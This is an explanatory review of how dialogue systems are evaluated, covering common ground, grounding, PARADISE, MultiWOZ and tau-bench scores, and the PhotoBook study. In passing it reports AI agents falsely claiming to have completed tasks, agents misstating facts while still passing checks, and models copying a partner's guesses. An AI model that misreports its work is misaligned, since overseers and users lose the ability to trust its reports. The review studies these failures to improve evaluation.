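# Evaluating dialogue systems: what task success and response quality miss about shared understanding

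## Common ground, repair and joint reasoning in conversation

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or writing, such as a telephone booking line, a voice assistant or a chatbot built on a large language model. Researchers usually evaluate such a system by checking whether the conversation met its goal (task success), for instance whether the caller got the right train ticket, or by rating its replies one at a time (response quality). To rate a reply, they compare it with a reference text or ask human raters or a language model to judge it. Neither method measures whether the two parties understood each other. A caller may get the right ticket because the system guessed well, and an accurate, fluent reply may answer a question the user did not mean to ask.

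Philosophers and psychologists worked out the main concepts for describing mutual understanding decades before language models existed, but evaluators have been slow to use them. In *Building Common Ground in Dialogue*, a survey that started from 448 papers, Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann observe that researchers still often leave out common ground when they compare language models.

### What common ground requires

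Common ground is what the participants in a conversation all accept and know that they all accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows with an example why that shared knowledge matters. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends the same message separately to Barney. Both men now believe she is coming, but neither knows that the other does. If Betty instead writes one message to both of them, her visit becomes common ground, and Fred can ask Barney "Where shall we take her?" and expect him to follow. After the separate messages, the same question would baffle Barney, although he has all the information he needs to answer it.

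In *Common Ground* (2002), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines common ground by adapting the definition of common belief. A proposition *p* is common belief in a group if everyone believes *p*, everyone believes that everyone believes *p*, and so on without end. It is common ground if everyone accepts *p* for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, and believing it is only the simplest reason. Suppose Alice says at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, and Bob knows that the glass holds mineral water. Bob may let it pass, since he can tell which man she means and the drink is beside the point. It is then common ground that the man is drinking a martini, though Bob does not believe it. People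 can therefore accept the same propositions while believing different ones, so an evaluator who cares about belief has to check it separately.

People are unlikely to hold an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on common ground, the first four levels contain 30 propositions about who believes what for two people, and more than 11,000 for a group of ten. Some theorists therefore stop at about three levels. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis instead replaced the series with a shared basis, such as Betty's joint email. Each man has evidence that the email exists, and the email indicates to each that both have this evidence and that Betty is coming. Lewis's account is finite, and it suits evaluators better because the basis is often an event that a transcript records, such as a statement and the reply to it.

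The contrast between the two sets of emails now has practical use for AI assistants that keep notes on their users. An assistant may hold many true facts about someone that the two of them never established together. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines the related problem of whether what a person and an assistant did establish survives when software compresses the conversation into stored memory and retrieves it in a later session.

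Stalnaker calls a context defective when the participants take different things for granted. In his model, this can happen only if at least one of them has a false belief, yet they may all be convinced that nothing is wrong. He assumes that each person has perfect access to her own beliefs, but she can still be wrong about the other person's, so the fact that something is *not* common ground need not itself be common ground. When such a difference lasts to the end of a conversation that closes in apparent agreement, the result is a hidden disagreement.

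### How people establish common ground

Speakers in Stalnaker's model say what they mean, and their listeners hear it correctly. Actual speakers hesitate and change course, and actual listeners mishear. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan asked what people do about this. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give the name grounding to the work of establishing that a listener has understood something well enough for the purpose at hand. (The word has an unrelated use, which Anikina and colleagues find to be the commoner one in language technology: linking words to objects, images or documents.)

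In Clark and Brennan's account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases, and uttering a sentence completes only the first. In the presentation phase, speaker A offers an utterance for B to consider, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence of understanding, A can believe that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence, assuming that A will believe B has understood once A registers it. After A's presentation, B may have failed to notice the utterance, noticed it without hearing it correctly, heard it correctly without understanding it, or understood it. B can be in different states for different parts of the same sentence.

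Understanding is never perfect, so people stop checking it when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion is stricter for some purposes than for others. In a study of British directory enquiries, callers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time, a precaution they would not need when gossiping. The two parties may also apply different criteria. A father teaching a five-year-old to use a machine may go on testing the boy long after the boy thinks he has understood.

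Negative evidence of understanding, such as "What?" or a puzzled look, shows that something went wrong. Clark and Brennan argue that people also look for positive evidence. If people treated the absence of negative evidence as proof of success, as many theories of language do, they would accept a great deal that they had little reason to accept. Positive evidence includes acknowledgements such as "uh huh" or a nod, continued attention, and a fitting next turn. If every "uh huh" needed an "uh huh" of its own, no exchange would ever end. A fitting next turn avoids this problem because a person who answers a question sensibly shows that she understood it and starts the next contribution at the same time.

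Clark and Brennan claim that people in conversation minimise their *joint* effort, from the start of a contribution to its mutual acceptance. Speakers sometimes depart from an older principle, which told them to compose a sentence the listener could grasp at once. They start badly and correct themselves, or offer a rough description in a questioning tone and wait for the other person to improve it, because composing the perfect sentence alone would often take the pair more effort. Minimising joint effort also helps explain why people prefer to correct their own slips before anyone asks, since the pair needs extra turns when the listener has to step in. The effort each technique takes also depends on the medium. An "okay" is easy to fit into a telephone call but awkward to time at a keyboard, so a lack of acknowledgements in a typed chat does not necessarily indicate a lack of understanding.

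Suppose Mara and Jonas are hanging pictures, and Mara says, "Hang the landscape by the door." This instruction is the presentation. She means a painting of a barn and has forgotten that a river scene is leaning against the same wall. Jonas understands "by the door", but he hears "the landscape" without knowing which one she means, so he asks, "The one with the river?" His question gives Mara negative evidence about the painting. Since he doesn't ask about the door, she also has some reason to think he understood the rest. She repairs the reference by saying, "No, the barn." Repair means correcting a misunderstanding, or something that could cause one, during the conversation. Jonas replies, "Right, barn by the door," and picks up the painting. He has now accepted her instruction in words and in action, and both know which picture goes where.

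If Jonas had said nothing and picked a landscape at random, he would have hung the barn by the door half the time, and anyone who inspected the wall would have found the job done. Mara would have believed that he understood her, but "the landscape" would have been just as ambiguous the next time she said it.

### Reasoning together

Mara and Jonas only settle what an instruction means. In joint reasoning, partners must also reach a conclusion by combining and revising what more than one of them contributes. Roschelle and Teasley (1995) supplied the standard vocabulary in *The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving*. They distinguish collaboration from cooperation, in which partners divide a task and each does a share. Collaborators maintain a shared conception of the problem, which they call a joint problem space. It contains the pair's goals, their description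 of the problem's current state, their awareness of what they could do next, and the associations that connect these. To maintain it, partners need ways to introduce and accept ideas, watch for signs that their meanings have diverged, and repair the divergences that get in the way.

Roschelle and Teasley's evidence is a close reading of about eight minutes of work by two 15-year-olds, whom they call Gary and Sam. On a computer screen a ball rose, slowed and fell back. The boys had to reproduce the motion by setting two arrows on a second object, one for its starting velocity and one for its acceleration, and the program did not tell them whether they had succeeded. They soon agreed on the directions of the arrows. Sam then tried one length after another, while Gary looked for a principle that would distinguish the two arrows' effects. They talked past each other until Gary gave up and began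 playing with the microphone. They began working together again when Gary asked whether the object was going up too slowly or too fast. Sam said too slowly, and Gary concluded that they should increase the initial speed. Roschelle and Teasley read this as one if-then rule spread over several turns by both boys: if the object rises too slowly, lengthen the velocity arrow. Until then both had used "initial speed" only as a name for the arrow.

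Roschelle and Teasley chose this single pair because it was among the most collaborative they had studied, so the case does not show how often people reason this way. It does show that joint reasoning leaves traces an observer can identify. They considered the session a success because the boys matched the motion, carried the new knowledge into later problems, and could each explain it convincingly in an interview afterwards.

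People need common ground to build a joint problem space, as Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) point out in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. But common ground does not guarantee joint reasoning. One partner can do all the thinking and announce each step while the other follows perfectly and says "okay".

### Three meanings of "alignment"

Writers on dialogue often call the coming together of two speakers "alignment", and the word covers at least three different things.

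In linguistic convergence, participants come to use the same words and forms for the same things. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) traces the idea to a maze game that Garrod and Anderson studied in 1987, whose players settled on a common scheme for describing locations. Such habits can be specific to a partner. Two people form a temporary agreement about how to think of an object, which psychologists call a conceptual pact, and this agreement does not include a newcomer. Pickering and Garrod later based a general theory of dialogue, the interactive-alignment model, on this kind of convergence.

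Belief agreement is the degree to which participants hold the same beliefs about what was said, what is true and what follows. It includes agreement on what a word means in the current task. *Alignment Games* (2026) gives "clear" and "professional" as examples of terms that nobody can fully define in advance, because their meaning depends on the situation and on earlier decisions. A person and a system may agree that a letter should be "professional" but interpret the word differently.

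In AI research, alignment most often means that a system's goals and values match human ones. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) proposes using conversation to achieve this, but distinguishes it from the alignment that happens within a dialogue. Value alignment is not the subject of dialogue evaluation, because a system's values don't determine whether it understands the user. A system with excellent values can still misunderstand which train a caller wants.

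Speakers' wording also doesn't always show whether they share a belief. Two people can both say "the landscape" and mean different paintings, while two others who use different names for a street may agree about where it is. Poelitz and colleagues warn that a language model trained on human conversation may also repeat a partner's terms or show other signs of grounding merely because such patterns are common in text, with no shared plan or goal behind them. They also doubt that mutual belief is a sensible aim between a person and a language model. In their benchmark, a person and an AI solve a puzzle together, and the evidence of common ground is coordinated action. Stalnaker's notion of acceptance may help a little here. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true, and an evaluator can test whether a program continues to treat something as true without first deciding whether it has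 beliefs.

### Outcome measures and process measures

Outcome measures describe how a dialogue ended, while process measures describe what happened between the participants along the way. *CollabSim* (2026), a method for experiments with groups of AI agents, uses both. In its trading game, the outcome is the agents' average wealth, and the process measures include the share of proposed trades that agents accept and the number of messages they send per accepted trade. Response quality fits neither description well, because it concerns the middle of the conversation but judges each reply by itself, without considering how the other participant interpreted it.

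Very different conversations can produce similar task scores, and the scores alone don't show the difference. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which two players, each looking at a private set of photographs, talk to find out which ones they share. Human pairs averaged 16.6 points out of 18, and pairs made of two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 15.0. But the people used about 340 words over 74 short turns, while the models used about 800 words in 15 long ones. These counts do not prove that the models understood each other less well.

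*Socioduality* (2026) makes the general point that an evaluator can judge an outcome correctly without knowing how the parties arrived at it. It also argues that differences in process deserve study even when later tests find no difference in performance. An engineer can care about process without accepting that second claim. Jonas reaches the same wall today whether he makes a lucky guess or asks, but only asking helps protect the pair from a misunderstanding next time.

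Process measures make it easy to mistake a smooth conversation for a good one. *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026) warns against this and adds that a system that treats every step back as a failure will penalise exploration. Gary and Sam would have scored badly on smoothness just before their breakthrough. A conversation that takes little effort can also be unsuccessful, so *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) weighs the quality of what a session produces against the effort of the interaction, rather than reporting either alone.

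Counts of words and turns measure how much the participants said but show little about whether they understood it. To assess understanding, an evaluator can examine grounding acts, wording, beliefs and reasoning. Grounding acts are utterances that present information or that accept, question or repair what was said. David Traum gave an early computational account of them in 1991. Wording shows whether the participants settle on shared terms and need fewer words as they go on. Beliefs seldom appear in full in a transcript, so the evaluator usually has to question the participants or infer their beliefs from their actions. Reasoning shows whose contributions went into the conclusion and whether anyone changed their mind before reaching it.

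## Task success and what it can hide

The simplest measure of task success is task completion, which is 1 if the end state of a dialogue meets the goal the evaluator set beforehand and 0 otherwise. The average over many dialogues is the completion rate.

Tests of AI agents still work this way. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, and the simulated user is a language model playing the customer. According to *TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the reward is 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent told the user everything the task required, and 0 otherwise. The check on what the agent told the user only searches its words for certain strings, so an agent that said there were 12 T-shirts when there were 10 still passed.

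### Inform, Success and joint goal accuracy

For years, researchers usually tested booking systems on MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 typed conversations between crowd workers, one playing a visitor to Cambridge and the other an assistant. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) precisely defines its two success scores. A dialogue counts towards the Inform rate if, for every kind of thing the user wants (such as a hotel or a train), the last option the system offered meets the user's constraints. It counts towards the Success rate if the system also supplied every detail the user was meant to ask for, such as a phone number.

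The scoring program has to infer which hotels a system is offering, because the systems write placeholders instead of names. When a reply contains a name placeholder, the program searches the database using the constraints the system has recorded so far and treats the results as the system's offer. It then compares them with the list of hotels that meet the user's real goal. Some researchers check whether one randomly chosen result is on the list. Others accept the offer if any result is on the list, and the strictest accept it only if every result is.

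In this kind of test, the system writes each reply to a recorded human dialogue, and the user's lines stay the same whatever it writes. Nekvinda and Dušek describe a case where the user asks for cheap Chinese food and UBAR, a system built on the language model GPT-2, asks which area the user prefers. The recorded user answers "Yes, go ahead and book it", because the human assistant had suggested a restaurant at that point. UBAR announces a booking, and the user's next line is that no booking is needed. The dialogue still counts towards both Inform and Success, because the restaurants UBAR's search returned were all on the goal list and UBAR supplied the address and postcode. Such a test would hardly reveal a misunderstanding, because the user's lines are replies to the human assistant rather than to the system.

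Acikgoz and colleagues replaced the recording with a simulated user who reacts to the system, but the scores can still miss mistakes. In one of their examples, a system recommends a restaurant although the database search returned nothing. Later turns overwrite the mistake, and the dialogue gets 100 per cent on both Inform and Success.

Joint goal accuracy directly measures whether the system's record of the user's constraints is correct. After each user turn, the evaluator compares that record with the correct one and counts the turn as right only if every constraint matches. The score is the share of turns that are right. It shows mistakes at the turn where they happen, but someone has to annotate the correct record for every turn.

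None of these scores depends on how long the dialogue took, so researchers often report length separately and treat shorter dialogues as better. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2026), by Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, reviewed 122 papers from a search that ended in 2021. Efficiency was among the four qualities that researchers evaluated most often, and the simplest way to measure it was by the number of turns or the time taken. Braggaar and colleagues point out that whether a short dialogue is a good one depends on the task, since someone booking a ticket usually wants to finish quickly, while someone chatting for pleasure may not.

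### PARADISE: success minus costs

Success and length can point in opposite directions. In the 1990s, two researchers compared a pair of telephone agents for train times. Agent A asked callers to confirm what it had heard ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"). Agent B slipped its guess into the next question and left callers to object. Agent A completed more transactions, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the researchers could not say which difference mattered more. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a formula to settle such cases:

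Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

The term κ (kappa) is task success corrected for chance. The evaluator lists the pieces of information that the two parties have to exchange, here the departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time, and compares the values they conveyed with a key. If P(A) is the share of values that match the key and P(E) is the share that would match by chance, then

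κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

so that κ is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. To estimate P(E), the evaluator takes the proportion of the key entries that each value makes up, squares it, and adds the squares. A task with few possible answers therefore gets a larger correction. In the paper's invented data for 100 dialogues, Agent A's values match the key 79.5 per cent of the time and P(E) is 0.079, which gives a κ of 0.777.

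Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the time taken, the number of utterances or the number spent on repair. N puts the measures on one scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Walker and colleagues ask people to rate their satisfaction after each dialogue, then use linear regression to find the weights α and wᵢ that best predict the ratings. A cost that users do not mind should therefore get a weight near zero.

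The worked example for PARADISE uses made-up data from 16 invented users to show the method. The regression gives κ a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78. It drops the total number of utterances, which is closely correlated with repairs. Agent A is more accurate than Agent B, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66, yet it scores −0.44 and Agent B scores 0.44. The difference falls short of conventional statistical significance. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that in later tests on three working systems, which handled email, voice dialling and train times, PARADISE could predict users' ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users.

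A misunderstanding lowers κ if it lasts to the end of the dialogue, but only adds to the costs if the parties correct it. In the sample dialogues, both agents mishear "Torino" but eventually find the right train, so κ is 1 for each. Agent A's dialogue has ten repair utterances, while Agent B's caller corrects the city and gives the time of day in the same utterance, which counts as half a repair. With the fitted weights, Agent B's dialogue scores about 0.6 higher, and callers may well prefer it. But the ten utterances counted as repair include Agent A's question about whether the caller wants to go to Milano, which it had heard correctly. The formula therefore subtracts for a grounding act that corrects nothing.

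### A hotel found by luck

Suppose a user asks for a cheap hotel in the north of a city with free parking. The city has four cheap hotels in the north, and three of them have free parking. The system records "cheap" and "north" but misses the parking. It offers one of the four, which happens to have free parking, and books it when the user accepts. In a longer version of the dialogue, the system records all three constraints and first asks, "Cheap, in the north, with free parking?" The user says yes, and the system books the same hotel.

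| Measure | Short dialogue, parking missed | Longer dialogue, parking confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 1 | 1 |
| Inform, one result drawn at random | 1 with probability 3/4 | 1 |
| Inform, any overlap accepted | 1 | 1 |
| Inform, every result must qualify | 0 | 1 |
| Joint goal accuracy | 0 of 2 user turns | 3 of 3 user turns |
| Utterances | 4 | 6 |

An evaluator who inspects only the booking gives both dialogues full marks, and one who also penalises length prefers the lucky one. If utterances had a weight of 0.5 in the PARADISE formula and a standard deviation of 4, the two extra utterances would lower the careful system's score by a quarter of a point. In PARADISE, κ might still reveal the error if the evaluator compares the key with the system's own record, which lacks the parking, but not if the evaluator compares it with the booked hotel, which has parking.

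Joint goal accuracy and the strict version of Inform both reveal the missing constraint because they depend on what the system recorded, though strict Inform would also miss it if all four hotels had parking. Neither measure gives credit for the confirming question. A system that recorded all three constraints without confirming them would get the same scores in four utterances, but its user couldn't tell it apart from the system that succeeded by luck.

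The difference matters when something changes. If the hotel is full, the system that missed the parking requirement will choose among the remaining three, one of which has no parking.

### What redundant words are for

If the system heard the request correctly, asking the user to confirm it adds no new information. People often make similarly redundant remarks to each other. Walker (1992), in *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, studied such remarks in recordings of a radio programme that gave callers financial advice. In one call, Ray asks whether his mother's income from a certificate of deposit rules her out as a dependant for tax purposes. The host, Harry, says, "yes it does." Ray replies, "it does," and Harry adds, "yup that knocks her out," but neither reply adds information about tax.

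Walker argues that they add information about the conversation. When Harry first answers, he can only suppose that Ray is paying attention, has heard him, has understood him and will draw the right conclusion. Ray's reply can support some or all of these assumptions. An "uh huh" is evidence of attention only. A repetition also shows that he heard the words, a paraphrase shows what he took them to mean, and a stated conclusion shows what he thinks follows. A belief that the other person has understood is only as strong as its weakest assumption, so a paraphrase is better evidence than a repetition. Walker takes the idea of a shared basis from David Lewis and adds that the evidence it supplies can be weak or strong.

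Checking also lets people disagree in time. Harry advises another caller, Ruth, to put 15 thousand dollars into a two-and-a-half-year certificate. She asks whether he means the full 15, he says yes, and she answers, "gee. not at my age." She confirmed what he was proposing before she turned it down.

Walker analysed 171 redundant utterances in 24 dialogues. She found little evidence that they were disguised questions, since only 28 had a questioning intonation, and although speakers often affirmed what the other had repeated, nobody denied it. She also doubted that people were merely filling airtime, because such remarks also occur off the radio and lack the usual signs of stalling. Her detailed account covers only about 30 per cent of the cases, mainly those where one person immediately echoes the other. She did not test whether dialogues with more redundancy went better.

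Walker was also lead author on PARADISE five years later. Its regression gives useful redundancy some protection that a fixed penalty on turns does not, since users who appreciate a confirmation can rate the dialogue higher. But users can rate only the dialogue they had. Someone whose hotel has parking by luck has no reason to mark the system down, and someone who answered an extra question may never learn what mistake it could have prevented.

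### From success to understanding

The case against treating success as evidence of understanding can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A task success score depends only on the end state of a dialogue.
2. A dialogue in which the parties understood each other and one in which they did not can reach the same end state.
3. Evaluators want to know how a system will do in cases where understanding would make the end states differ.

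The first two points imply that the score cannot distinguish the two kinds of dialogue. Given the third point as well, evaluators need some other evidence.

Besides the end state, Success and the τ-bench reward check whether the system mentioned certain facts along the way, but not how the user understood them. Relying on the end state also protects an evaluation from agents' false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that say they have completed a task when they have not. It uses the database check in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because an agent's claims cannot change the result, whereas language models acting as judges systematically miss these false claims. An evaluator who replaced end-state checks with an impression of how well the conversation went would lose that protection.

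There is good evidence that a dialogue can complete its task despite serious faults along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined the τ-bench successes of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Using GPT-5 to judge each transcript on six criteria, they found that between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes violated at least one. They also found that some successes were accidents caused by quirks of the simulated user. Only one of the six criteria directly covers whether the agent respected and correctly interpreted what the user said, so the range doesn't estimate how often agents misunderstand people. Most of the other criteria concern company policy and honest reporting, and 78 per cent of Kimi's violations were breaches or misstatements of policy. Luck is more obvious in a game from *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026), where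 two models look for the one person on both their lists and often just guess names until they find a match.

Whether evaluators want to predict other cases depends on their purpose. A company that wants to know how many of last month's callers got a ticket can count tickets. But most evaluations test a system on a few hundred invented tasks to decide whether to use it with other people, another database, and requests that change halfway through. Dropping the parking constraint did no harm in a city where most cheap hotels have parking, but it would do a lot of harm in a city where few do.

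### Do lucky successes average out?

A defender of success rates could accept all this about single dialogues and still argue that, over a thousand of them, a system that keeps dropping constraints will surely fail often enough to lower its average.

Some simple arithmetic shows how far this reply works. Let *u* be the share of dialogues in which the system understood the whole request, and *g* the chance that it succeeds anyway when it did not. If understanding always leads to success, the success rate is

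*s* = *u* + (1 − *u*)*g*

Running more dialogues brings the measured rate closer to *s* but doesn't narrow the gap between *s* and *u*. Suppose system X understands 60 per cent of requests, system Y understands 80 per cent, and three quarters of the misunderstood requests succeed by luck. Their success rates are 90 and 95 per cent. In a city where only one in five misunderstood requests succeeds by luck, the rates would be 68 and 84 per cent. The first pair of rates ranks the systems correctly but shows a gap of 5 percentage points, when their understanding differs by 20.

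The ranking is reliable only if both systems are equally lucky. If luck led to task success after three quarters of X's misunderstandings but only a fifth of Y's, X would score 90 per cent and Y 84, so X would rank higher despite understanding less often.

An evaluator who knew *g* could correct for it, since the equation rearranges to *u* = (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). This has the same form as κ in PARADISE, so correcting success for luck is an old idea. But PARADISE estimates chance from how often each value appears in the key. A real system's chance of succeeding by luck also depends on the database's contents, the system's defaults, and its partner's behavior.

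Figures from MultiWOZ suggest that luck does differ between systems. Nekvinda and Dušek scored 13 systems by a strict method and again by an "optimistic" one, which accepts any overlap with the goal list and is more forgiving in two other ways. DAMD's Inform rate rose from 57.9 to 73.7 per cent, overtaking UniConv's, which rose only from 66.7 to 67.5. Nekvinda and Dušek conclude that DAMD has trouble keeping track of what the user asked for and that the optimistic method hides this. UniConv had less to gain because its input included the correct record of the user's constraints. Since the optimistic method made all three changes at once, overlap alone may not explain the whole rise. Still, the method helped most where the system's record was poor, and using more dialogues would not have corrected that.

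The defender is right in two situations. If the conditions of use match those of the test, the success rate is a fair forecast of success in use, whatever caused the successes. If the test makes lucky success very unlikely, *g* is close to zero and success is much better evidence of understanding.

### The PhotoBook study

The photograph-matching experiment by Imai and colleagues shows how a partner's behaviour can help a player succeed by luck. In the game, PhotoBook, each player has three photographs and marks each one "common" if their partner also has it or "different" if not. The photographs look alike, so a description such as "the one with the dog" may not identify one. They reappear in later rounds, so players can reuse descriptions that worked. Each player earns a point for every correct mark, so a pair can score up to 6 points in a round and 18 over three rounds.

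Imai and colleagues ran 150 games of self-play, in which copies of one model talk to each other. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, models from 2024 and 2025, each played the same 50 games for three rounds. The researchers compared these games with an existing collection of 2,506 human dialogues.

Their suite has four metrics. Grounding efficiency considers the score together with the number of words and turns used to reach it. Content alignment uses CLIPScore, an automatic estimate of how well a text fits a picture. A second version subtracts the text's average fit to the other pictures, to test whether a description singles out the right one. Lexical adaptation uses the word novelty rate, which tracks how much new wording players introduce from round to round. Human-likeness compares the models' dialogues as a group with people's. A program turns each dialogue into a list of numbers,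 and the "energy distance" measures how far apart the two groups are, allowing for the spread within each.

| Players | Score (of 18) | Words | Turns | Distance from human dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.62 | 338 | 74.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 | 800 | 14.7 | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.52 | 428 | 23.1 | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.62 | 806 | 15.5 | 63% |

GPT-4.1's scores were closest to people's, but GPT-4o-mini behaved most like them. GPT-4o-mini also improved from round to round, as people did, while the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude fell. By the third round, people were using far fewer words and turns, and their wording became consistent faster than the models' did.

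Imai and colleagues found no relation between how full the descriptions were, as measured by CLIPScore, and the score in the same round. People had the lowest CLIPScores and the best results, probably because a pair that has already agreed on a photograph can refer to it in a few words that would mean little to anyone else or to the program that computes CLIPScore.

Some of these differences may reflect the set-up. The models had to produce every turn and submit their marks in a fixed computer format, which does little to encourage the quick "got it?" and "yep" of human chat. Distance from human dialogues also depends partly on style, and two programs could understand each other well in a style no person would use.

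The evidence about copied guesses is more informative because it concerns how the models earned their points. GPT-4.1 often revealed its marks during the conversation, and its partner tended to adopt them. Suppose one player announces "common, different, common" for her three photographs. Her partner has a different set in a different order, so her marks are not a reliable guide to his. But if his correct answers happen to be "common, different, common" too, copying hers gives him a full score even if he hasn't worked out which photographs they share. There are only eight possible sets of answers, and the two players' correct answers coincided in 56 of 150 rounds, or 37 per cent.

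Imai and colleagues compared scores in rounds where the answers coincided and rounds where they didn't. A pair that works out the answers by talking should do about equally well in both. People did, with a difference of 0.08 points in the paper's text, or 0.06 in a figure caption. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points higher out of 6 when the answers coincided, and the other two models also scored markedly higher.

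The 1.10 points show how much GPT-4.1's result depended on correct answers that happened to match. They are not the net gain from copying, since a player who copies also loses points when the answers differ. If the correct answers had never matched and nothing else had changed, GPT-4.1's average would have been about 1.2 points lower out of 18. Playing more games of the same kind would only have measured the inflated average more precisely.

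When Imai and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 not to reveal or hint at its guesses, the gap shrank from 1.10 points to 0.26, the smallest of any model they tested. But the new prompt also included a request for short, precise questions, a promise of higher scores for shorter dialogues, and an explanation that one player's "Image 1" might be the other's "Image 3". Because of that explanation, it is unclear how much of the original copying was deference to the partner and how much was confusion about whose pictures the numbers referred to.

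## Response quality as scored by references, raters and language models

Many conversations have no end state for an evaluator to check. If someone asks a chatbot how to handle a quarrel with a sister, no database records whether the conversation succeeded. Researchers therefore often give the system a conversation up to some point and score only the next reply it writes.

### Overlap with a reference reply

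The oldest automatic scores came from machine translation and summarisation. BLEU, the best known, measures how much of a reply's wording also occurs in a reference, which is usually what a person said at that point. For sequences of *n* words, the evaluator computes

Pₙ = (sequences in the reply that also occur in the reference) / (all sequences in the reply)

and counts a repeated sequence no more often than the reference contains it. The commonest version combines the values for sequences of one to four words:

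BLEU-4 = b · (P₁ · P₂ · P₃ · P₄)^(1/4)

The factor *b* is 1 unless the reply is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score.

Suppose a user has been looking at two hotels, only one of which has parking, and says, "Book the hotel for two nights." The human assistant's reply, which serves as the reference, was "I have booked the hotel for two nights." Two systems reply differently:

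| Reply | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| "Did you want the hotel with parking?" | 0 |
| "I have booked the hotel for ten nights." | 0.71 |

The question shares "the hotel" with the reference but no sequence of three words, so P₃ is 0, which makes the whole product 0. (Some versions of BLEU smooth the zeros into small positive numbers.) The second reply books the wrong number of nights, but seven of its eight words match the reference.

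Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested whether such scores agree with people. They had people rate several systems' replies to casual conversations on Twitter and technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. On Twitter, a version of BLEU that uses sequences of one and two words agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the replies in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) On Ubuntu, no metric had a correlation distinguishable from zero. Inconsistent raters can't explain these figures, because the ratings of two randomly chosen halves of the raters correlated at about 0.95.

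Even the 0.36 depended a lot on words that carry little meaning. It fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed common words and punctuation. They also tried metrics that give credit for related words as well as identical ones, and these did no better. This is unsurprising because a clarifying question and a booking confirmation mean different things, yet either can be the right reply.

### Scores without a reference

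A person can judge a reply without a reference. In a rating study, people read the conversation and give the reply a mark, often from 1 to 5, for qualities such as relevance or for quality overall. Raters use such scales differently, so some evaluators show them two replies and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model converts many such choices into a score *s* for each system by assuming that

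P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two systems with equal scores should each win half the time, and a system that scores 1 point higher than another should win about 73 per cent of the time. Raters' choices don't record their reasons. If raters prefer a confident answer to a question, a system that asks questions will score lower, even when the confident answer is based on a misunderstanding.

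Because human ratings are slow and expensive, researchers have built programs to imitate them. DialogRPT was trained on Reddit posts to predict which replies people would vote for and respond to. UniEval is a language model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a reply. Evaluators can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge, without special training, by giving it the conversation, the reply and some criteria and asking for a score.

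Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, compared these methods. They tried taking the judge's mark directly and also weighting each possible mark *v* by the probability P(v) that the model gives it:

S = Σ v · P(v)

If a judge assigns a probability of 60 per cent to a score of 4 and 40 per cent to a score of 5, the weighted average is 4.4. When GPT-4o gave marks directly, their rank correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.56 on one collection of conversations and 0.62 on another. The correlations for DialogRPT were 0.02 and 0.18.

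Vasselli and colleagues also corrupted good replies and counted how often each metric scored the corrupted version higher. Some corruptions repeated the previous turn, so that the reply to "What did you want to drink?" was the same question. On everyday conversations, UniEval scored such repetitions above the original reply 76 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 48 per cent and GPT-4o 6 per cent. Repetition is a fault in this example, but a metric that penalized all repetition would wrongly mark down the radio callers Walker studied, whose echoes gave the host evidence that they had heard him.

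### The LAPDOG re-examination

Researchers kept using overlap metrics long after Liu and colleagues' critique. LAPDOG, a 2023 system, plays a character in conversation. It receives a persona of a few sentences, such as "I'm in the third grade", and retrieves a short story to add detail. Its developers used overlap with reference replies to train and evaluate it, and it scored higher than a baseline without the stories.

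Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, reproduced that advantage and then found that the program was dropping turns from the conversations and assigning some of the remaining ones to the wrong speaker. In one conversation, a speaker says "A little bit" when asked whether she likes country music, but LAPDOG received her answer without the question. BLEU could not reveal these errors because it compares the reply only with the reference, not with the conversation.

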